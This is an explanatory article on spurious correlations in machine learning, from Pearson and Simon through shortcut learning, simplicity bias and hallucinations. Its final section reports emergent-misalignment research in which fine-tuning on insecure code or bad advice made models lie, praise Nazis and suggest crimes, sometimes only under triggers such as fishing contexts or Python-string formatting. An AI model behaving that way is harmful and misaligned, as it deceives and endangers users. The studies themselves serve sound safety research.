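# Spurious correlations in learned systems, and when a correlation counts as a causal explanation

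## What makes a correlation spurious?

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two quantities that arises without either causing the other. Statisticians have used the term since 1897, mostly to warn against reading causes into data. A machine learning system learns whatever predicts the answer in its training examples, including patterns that predict it only by accident or because of how the data was gathered. A system that relies on these patterns can do well in testing and then fail elsewhere.

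A study of chest X-rays became a standard example of a spurious correlation. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia. Each image had a label, the answer that the network should learn to give. For most images, software produced the label from the radiologist's report. A feature is any property of the input that can vary with the label, such as a white patch in the lung or the lettering in the corner of the image.

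The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Memorisation cannot explain the gap, because the network was trained on none of the test X-rays. Oddly, the same network scored lower on each hospital's X-rays separately than on the two sets combined, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

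The reason was the difference in pneumonia rates, which were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. About nine in ten of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the clear ones from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to sort most of the films correctly. Ranking the films by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone scored 0.861. The hospitals were also easy to tell apart. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Heatmaps showed that this second network responded to a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, although most regions of an NIH film were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Later accounts, including *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), describe the pneumonia network as responding to the token, but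 the study reports no such finding for that network.

To test whether the hospital influenced the network's pneumonia predictions, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 at those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the films there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but all four unequal splits raised the score at the two hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. The move to Indiana is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Networks trained at a single hospital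 lost accuracy at the other large one but showed no significant loss in Indiana, so distribution shift does not always cause a detectable loss of accuracy.

The five patient sets are good evidence that the hospital of origin caused the network to give a higher probability of pneumonia. However, having an X-ray at Mount Sinai does not give people pneumonia, since the same patient X-rayed in Indiana would have the same lungs. The hospital therefore belongs in a correct explanation of the model (what causes its output) but not in an explanation of the world (what causes the thing that the model predicts).

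The hospital had some causal influence on the label, though none on the disease. Mount Sinai's rate was high partly because most of its films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because the software there marked a film as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A correlation can also be present in the data without the model using it. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, separates the attributes that correlate with the label from the subset on which the trained model relies.

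### Where correlations come from

The simplest source of a correlation is direct causation. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon changes the range of the tides, so the two correlate. For a classifier, the causation often runs from label to feature, as when pneumonia produces the white patch on an X-ray film.

Tidal range also correlates with how bright the night is. The moon is a common cause, meaning that it causes both and neither causes the other. Lighting the shore with floodlights would therefore not change the tide. The correlation is still reliable, and a forecaster with no tide table could make decent use of it. The pooled X-rays had much the same structure, since the hospital determined how the film looked and correlated with how ill the patients were.

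Selection on a shared effect is harder to notice, because it creates a correlation where the population has none. Suppose one person in ten in a town has pneumonia, one in ten has a broken leg, and the two conditions are independent. The hospital admits everyone with at least one of these conditions and no one else. Among patients with a broken leg, 10% have pneumonia, the same rate as in the town, but every patient without a broken leg has pneumonia, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn that a broken leg is strong evidence against pneumonia.

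Quantities that change over time can correlate merely because both have a trend. The statistician Ronald Fisher pointed to a correlation between apple imports and the divorce rate (*Correlation, Causation, and Confusion*, The New Atlantis). Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, studied the mechanism with two regular waves of the same period, one a quarter-period behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is usually close to a rising or falling straight line, which makes the correlation close to +1 or −1. Yule thought such correlations would fade if the record were long enough.

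The last source is chance, which produces more spurious correlations as more features are tested. A test at the 5% level flags an irrelevant feature 5% of the time, so someone who tests 1,000 irrelevant features should expect 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false positives. If the features are independent, the count will usually fall between about 36 and 64. A larger sample makes the false correlations weaker but does not reduce their number. Retesting the 50 features on a fresh sample works better, because only two or three would be likely to pass again.

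### From Pearson to Simon

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, introduced the term in an 1897 paper on the measurement of organs, and what he had in mind was a trap in the arithmetic. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains it with bones. Measure three bones, group the measurements in threes at random, and divide the first and the second in each group by the third. The measurements are unrelated, yet the two ratios correlate, because a large third bone makes both ratios small. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the standard deviations of the three measurements, each divided by its mean, the correlation is approximately

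v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)).

This comes to 0.5 when all three bones are equally variable and 0.8 when the third is twice as variable as the others.

Pearson also used the word for correlations created by mixing populations. In a passage reproduced on the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, he wrote that a mixture of groups will show some correlation even if none of the groups does, and that this correlation "may properly be called spurious". Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* adds that mixing two uncorrelated records creates a correlation unless the records have the same average on at least one of the two variables. The pneumonia study is an example. NIH and Mount Sinai films differ in both appearance and pneumonia rate. In the balanced patient set, the pneumonia rates were equal, so the hospital no longer predicted the label, even if the films still looked different.

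Neither of Pearson's cases came with a general account of what separates a spurious correlation from a genuine one. The usual test in applied statistics uses a third variable. In *Problems of causal analysis in the social sciences*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes says that two variables are, roughly speaking, spuriously correlated if their correlation vanishes once a third is "held constant". The third variable then screens off the other two from each other, which means that they are independent once its value is fixed. For example, among nights with the same phase of the moon, knowing the tide doesn't help predict how light it is.

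A correlation can disappear when a third factor is held fixed and still be causal. A light switch and a lamp are correlated, and the correlation disappears once the current in the wire is fixed, yet the switch does turn on the lamp. Holding a third factor fixed therefore can't distinguish a common cause from an intermediate step. For this reason, the economist and social scientist Herbert Simon gave "spurious" a causal meaning in his 1954 paper *Spurious Correlation: A Causal Interpretation*. Deciding whether a correlation is spurious in Simon's sense requires assumptions about what can influence what, as well as data. According to the principle of the common cause, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach put forward in 1956, if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they share a cause that removes the correlation when held fixed. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein,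 2022) restates Simon's sense in terms of an intervention, which changes one factor from outside and lets the rest respond. A feature is spurious if it carries information about the label but intervening on the feature would not change the label.

### Definitions in machine learning

Many machine learning papers still use "spurious" in Simon's sense. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a spurious attribute as one that is causally irrelevant to the label but correlates with it in the training data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, likewise describe a connection that is statistical but not causal, such as the one between blue backgrounds and boats. They also prove, for the regression models they study, that such a connection can improve accuracy as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is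 why ordinary testing does not reveal the problem.

Other definitions refer to change between settings. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), whose work is discussed at length in Moneda's *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (2021), call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining the spurious part of the input as the label multiplied by a strength that varies between environments, plus noise. The label produces the spurious feature in this formula, which conflicts with definitions that call spurious features "causally irrelevant" to the label.

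Simon's definition and the test of stability classify symptoms differently. Suppose a rash appears in 90% of people with some disease and in 1% of people without it. The rash does not cause the disease, so Simon's definition, read strictly, makes the correlation spurious. The same goes for the white patch in the lung, which would leave a pneumonia detector with nothing legitimate to detect. The rash does much better on the test of stability, since it is 90 times as common in the sick as in the healthy wherever the doctor works. But the probability that a person with the rash has the disease changes with how common the disease is. It is 91% where one person in ten has the disease and 48% where one in a hundred does. Whether the relation "holds" therefore depends on whether one means how much more common the rash is in the sick or how likely a person with the rash is to be sick.

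A third group of definitions appeals to the task. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, describes spurious features as non-essential ones, such as backgrounds, textures and secondary objects, although it too adds that the correlations tend to change when the data shift. The pneumonia study mentions a case in which a non-essential feature could have a stable correlation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show tubes, and a network may learn to find the tube. That correlation could hold in every hospital, but the network would still be useless in an emergency department for the patients who matter most, those whom nobody has treated yet.

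Another definition is purely statistical and makes no reference to causes, settings or tasks. Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in language tasks every correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious, because context can always reverse the meaning of a word. Eisenstein tested the proposal on an artificial language of restaurant reviews, with sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Then 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, although replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review. Now suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb. "Delicious" then appears as often in complaints ("was not delicious") as in praise. Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment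 by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. So correlation with the label is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to have a causal effect on it.

Eisenstein concluded that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the domain. The chest tube and rash examples support that conclusion, and the definition tied to the task handles both. Under that definition, a core feature has the relation to the label that the task calls for, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without having that relation. Someone must therefore specify what the task calls for, and Bell and Wang found in a survey of the literature that researchers differ on this.

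### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation words are a hard case for any of these definitions. In natural language inference, a common test of language understanding, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the examples often made a contradiction by negating the first sentence, so "not" predicts the label "contradiction". Researchers routinely list "not" as a spurious feature, but a reader needs it to judge whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier sentence.

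Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, classify such cases by two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature with something else that fits the context changes the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature into an example with neither makes the label appear. For the film title "Titanic" in a review, both probabilities are zero, apart from odd sentences that compare another film to it. Punctuation is equally irrelevant. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. A model should therefore ignore the title but use the negation, and it errs only if it relies on the negation alone.

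Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its sufficiency, which makes the word "not" spurious. *Probing the Probes* (2025), on how concepts appear inside neural networks, calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it, a definition that would exclude "not". Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since some context can cancel the effect of almost any word. Their distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful, because the two kinds respond differently to the same treatment.

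Their experiments used RoBERTa-large, a language model, and two features. One was a pair of exclamation marks, which was irrelevant to the label. The other was the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which is often relevant to whether one follows from the other but does not determine it. In one experiment, they trained the model only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, keeping all labels equally common, and then tested it on the other group. This made little difference for the exclamation marks but a large one for word overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. Labeling a high-overlap pair may require only the fact that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, whereas labeling a low-overlap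 pair may require the fact that northern Canada is cold.

Deleting the feature gave a similar contrast. The researchers removed each feature step by step from the model's representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. They checked that the feature was gone with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from that activity. Removing the exclamation marks reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the minority examples, presumably because it also removed other information that the model needed.

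Necessary features are also harder to test for. To see whether a model ignores a film title, one can swap the title and check whether the output changes. This test doesn't work for a word like "not", because removing it should change the output. Instead, one has to keep the feature and vary the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties. For example, RoBERTa-large was tested on sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. It scored 93.6% on pairs from the dataset it was trained on, and 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. But the HANS pairs also contain passives and words like "probably", which were rare in the training data, so some of the drop may reflect weak grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

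## Why do trained systems rely on spurious features?

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training examples. The model can therefore use any feature that lowers this average, whether core or spurious. The average also hides failures on small groups. Only 0.85% of the 162,000 celebrity photographs in CelebA show blond men, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network to distinguish blond from dark hair in these photographs. Its accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% for blond men.

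### A worked example

Suppose a classifier uses two features to choose between two equally common labels. The core feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The spurious feature agrees with it in 95% of training cases but only 50% of cases after deployment. The two features are independent given the label.

The best classifier on the training data weighs each feature by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the feature is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The core feature's weight is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and the spurious feature's is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When the features agree, the weights add up to 5.14, which corresponds to a 99.4% probability that they are right. When they disagree, the spurious feature's weight is larger by about 0.7, which corresponds to a 68% probability that it is right. The classifier therefore always follows the spurious feature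 then, and its accuracy falls from 95% in training to 50% in use. A classifier using only the core feature would have stayed at 90%. The classifier is also overconfident in use, where it is right only 90% of the time when the features agree.

How much a spurious feature hurts depends on what other features the model can use. A second core feature, as good as the first and independent of it given the label, would prevent most of the damage. When the two core features agree, their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds that of the spurious feature, which therefore decides the prediction only when they disagree. The classifier would score 98.1% in training and 90% in use.

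A common experiment with coloured digits has nearly the same structure. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour matches the label in 80% of one batch of training images and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on grey versions of the digits scored 73.0% on the test.

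### A preference for simple features

In these examples, the spurious feature is the better predictor during training. Networks can also rely on a feature that predicts only as well as the alternatives, or worse, if it is simpler. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as the feature allows.

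In one experiment, four kinds of image network learned from pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. The networks could have used the vehicles, since one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits. But all four relied on the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on the output, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

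In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. Pressure to lower average error can't explain this result, because the complex features would have given lower error even on an ordinary test.

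Later work supports the preference for simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defined features rigorously and showed that networks with one hidden layer have the bias. Bombari and Mondelli used a different measure, which treats a feature as simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as with a uniformly blue background. When they evened out the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck pictures, their models relied on the backgrounds less. The preference can also do harm without an obvious spurious feature. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network trained on balanced data can do worse on one group than another only because that group is more complex for it.

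The claim that networks ignore complex features altogether needs more qualification, because even a few exceptions in the training data can make a large difference. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the digits matched the label in every training picture. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the experiment with digits that matched in 95% or 99% of the pictures, and the networks then learned the vehicles well.

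### Early features crowd out later ones

A network may rely on spurious features partly because it learns some features sooner than others. Under the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the gradient from an example, which determines how much the example changes the network's weights, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training, p is about 0.5. Once colour alone has raised p to 0.99, 1 − p has fallen fiftyfold to 0.01, and the example contributes almost nothing to learning the shape of the digit.

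*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" in an analysis of features that appear more often than others. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that it occurs in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength, where further strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also demonstrated it with points on a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the two labels, the network ignored one of the two dimensions. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard methods against overfitting did not help.

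If this explanation is right, keeping the network from becoming too confident should let it learn more features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on large outputs. Accuracy on the coloured test digits rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, and a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on the hair task from 40.4% to 83.2%. The network still learned colour, but colour no longer overrode shape. The digit result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test images to choose the training settings, as is usual for this task.

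Starvation can also be useful. When the early features are reliable, it may protect a network from fitting weaker patterns that are only noise.

### Memorising the exceptions

A network with enough parameters can reach zero training error by memorising every example that its general rule gets wrong. In the worked example, a network with 1,000 training cases would have to memorise about 100 exceptions if it relied on the core feature but only about 50 if it relied on the spurious one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation.

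They varied the size of their models on the hair task and on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with backgrounds, mostly waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. To protect the small groups, they gave every group the same total weight in training. On the hair task, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test, while networks large enough to make no training errors misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best large model had 42.4%. Larger models did better on average in both tasks.

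Simulations supported the explanation. Large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the majority was big enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better. This suggested throwing away most of the majority examples, so that memorising the minority is no longer the easier solution. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

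Size cannot be the whole cause, however, because models of every size did badly on the worst group when trained without the extra weight on small groups. Bombari and Mondelli later studied this ordinary kind of training on data where, unlike in the worked example, the spurious feature adds no information once the core feature is known. With plenty of such data, linear regression gives the spurious feature almost no weight, unless a penalty on large weights favors spreading the weight over correlated features. They proved that a certain type of network with far more parameters than training examples behaves as if it had such a penalty. The strength of this effect depends on the network's design, and in one of their simulations it was close to zero.

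### Many models that fit equally well

In the worked example, the training data favour the spurious feature, so every well-trained classifier fails in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture, so the best predictor on the training data has to use them. But the marks would be missing if the network were used to help the doctor make that judgement.

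D'Amour and colleagues focused on underspecification, which means that a training procedure could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary tests. If both features in the worked example always matched the label in training, the data would give a model no reason to favour the core feature, and it could score 100% on held-out data using either feature or any mixture of the two.

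"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tests for underspecification, in which the same training process can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. Models for images, medical scans, text and health records were retrained with changes only to arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The retrained models were about equally accurate on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which examine particular subgroups or altered inputs. A structural failure, in which the training data itself rewards the use of a spurious feature, would have lowered all the models' stress-test scores by similar amounts.

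However, the choice between equally good models is sometimes systematic. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks with different designs and training methods all relied on the simplest feature, and so did ensembles of independently trained networks. Agreement between retrained models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the core feature.

### Encoding a feature without relying on it

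A network that relies on a spurious feature may still encode the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures, 95% of which had a background that matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. When every training picture had a matching background, the two accuracies were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5%. The network's score for a picture was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, much as the classifier in the worked example adds log-odds. A misleading background could therefore outweigh a bird that the network could identify.

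These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they may have learned to encode birds before they were trained on the backgrounds. But networks without earlier training gave similar results. Some of them misclassified every mismatched picture in the worst group, yet a probe could still read the core feature from their representations with high accuracy. The exception was the combination of digits and vehicles with a perfect correlation, where the core feature was much more complex than the spurious one.

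Retraining only a network's last layer, which combines the features from earlier layers into a prediction, can reduce its reliance on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a small set of new examples in which the spurious correlation did not hold. On standard tests, their method matched or outperformed the best existing methods, most of which require training a whole network. Reusing the original training examples for this step worked less well. The method requires examples that break the correlation, so someone usually has to suspect the spurious feature first.

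The repair's success shows that early features can dominate a network's output without preventing it from learning the others, which limits what gradient starvation can explain. Finding the core feature in a network's representation therefore does not show that the network's predictions depend on it.

### Fine-tuning language models

Language models first learn to predict text, then undergo further training, called fine-tuning, to make their responses more useful. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single responses marked as good or bad.

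The researchers planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and then tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table gives the average accuracy of three Llama models, in per cent, first for the 10% condition and then for the 90% condition.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good responses contain a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
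| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: good responses contain a common word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: good responses contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: the answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: the good response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

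Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths, while SFT does better on questions about documents. But most of the gaps between the methods were already present at 10%, so they may have little to do with the planted patterns. The change from 10% to 90% is better evidence of the patterns' effect, and it was usually small. The largest losses came from SFT on the document questions, especially when most training responses were "no answer", which the models presumably learned to give too often. A third task, following instructions, was less informative because accuracy was low throughout and close to zero for two of its three patterns.

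The required words and dates hardly affected accuracy, but this doesn't show that the models ignored them, because a model can add an unnecessary "the" to a correct answer as easily as to a wrong one. One would have to count the added words to find out whether a model had learned the pattern.

Response length is a more familiar spurious feature in training on preferences. Developers often train a reward model to predict how much people will like a response, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. If people in the training data tended to choose longer responses, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. Shuieh and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models trained on preferences learned only to write longer responses. Unlike an image classifier, which cannot change the background of a photograph, a language model can make any response longer, so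 training can increase the spurious feature as well as the model's reliance on it.

### Confident hallucinations

Spurious correlations can also cause hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the associated attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. The researchers trained small language models on half of the profiles, then asked them about people who were not in the training data.

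The researchers tested several ways to detect hallucinations. Most measured how uncertain the model was about the words it produced, and one used a probe on the model's internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose to 0.9. The researchers also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people they had not learned about. At higher ρ, the models gave this answer less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned about. These problems were as severe in models with a billion parameters as in models with 100 million.

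Detectors based on confidence work only if a model is less confident when it is guessing. A strong correlation breaks this condition. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time, so a model can be justifiably confident about a stranger's birth city from the surname alone. High confidence then no longer separates learned facts from guesses that fit the pattern.

Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide neural networks. They assumed data with some regions where 99% of the examples have the same label and others where the labels are random. With enough data, a model that fits all its training examples and still generalises becomes almost as confident about new cases in the predictable regions as the pattern warrants. A confidence threshold low enough to accept the facts it has learned will also accept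 these guesses. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but useless for new cases. The proof does not cover probes, so the only evidence that probes fail comes from the experiments.

The researchers also tested four larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on a set of factual questions. They could not control the correlations in these models' training data, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. In two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the answers with the most overlap. This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment, because questions with more overlap may differ in other ways, such as being about better-known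 people.

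## How can training in one domain change behaviour in another?

In the surname experiment, a correlation between two facts shaped a model's answers about people it had no data on. Language models can also link kinds of behaviour that merely occur together in their training text. For example, code with a hidden security hole probably has a malicious author more often than secure code does. If a model has learned that association, further training on insecure code could make it more likely to produce other things that malicious people write, even on subjects unrelated to programming.

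### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered such an effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, it gave such answers to neutral questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

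Two control conditions narrowed down the cause. Models trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, so training on programming was not enough to produce it. In the other condition, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. This control is more informative because it changes only the reason for writing the code. The flawed code therefore can't explain the effect on its own; the context also had to suggest bad intent.

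Some of the same researchers later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" data does give misaligned answers when the question resembles the training prompts, for instance by mentioning an educational purpose (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). The legitimate reason had restricted the misalignment to certain contexts but had not prevented it.

In their clearest example, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of the answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. These rates are rough, since the researchers sampled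 only 100 answers per question, but they show that a spurious feature can affect more than the behaviour it accompanied in training. Fish predicted poison in the recipes, and the model then gave other kinds of harmful answers in settings related to the sea.

The same thing happened with code. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%. Instructing the models to format their answers as Python strings raised the rates to 22.3% and 31.2%, respectively.

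### Replications

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the basic effect at OpenAI and extended it to training on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not produce it. When asked how to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples of them, also produced misalignment.

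Results in open models are more mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared versions of each model trained on secure and insecure code, with two training runs per model. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large models, became more misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in only one run, and six, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did so in neither. Larger models may therefore be more prone to the effect, but size does not guarantee it.

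Nadaf tried to replicate the result of the educational control and couldn't. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measurement found that the first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more than the first step on the educational version. However, by a related measure, a step on ordinary conversation pointed in that direction more than either. Implied intent seems to have a small effect in this model compared with the other effects of training.

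Measurements of how quickly a model recovers from emergent misalignment can themselves depend on a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment rate of their GPT-4o model to 0.1%, and that the same amount of training on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and saw it recover equally fast with only 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared after they matched the lengths. This does not refute the GPT-4o result, which used other data.

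### The persona account

A model fine-tuned to give bad car advice can also start suggesting bank robbery. Wang and colleagues propose that both behaviours come from one cause inside the network. A model trained on large amounts of text learns to continue the speech of many characters, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the representation of a malicious character because this makes bad advice more probable. That representation also affects answers on other subjects, so the model misbehaves there too.

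The researchers looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active units out of many. Theirs had 2.1 million units, each associated with a direction in the space of the model's activity. They selected the 1,000 units whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then "steered" the model with each unit by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity, and observed the output.

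Adding the directions of ten units made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The strongest unit, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Across all the subjects of the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature's activity had increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

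In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that ordinary text supplied the association before fine-tuning.

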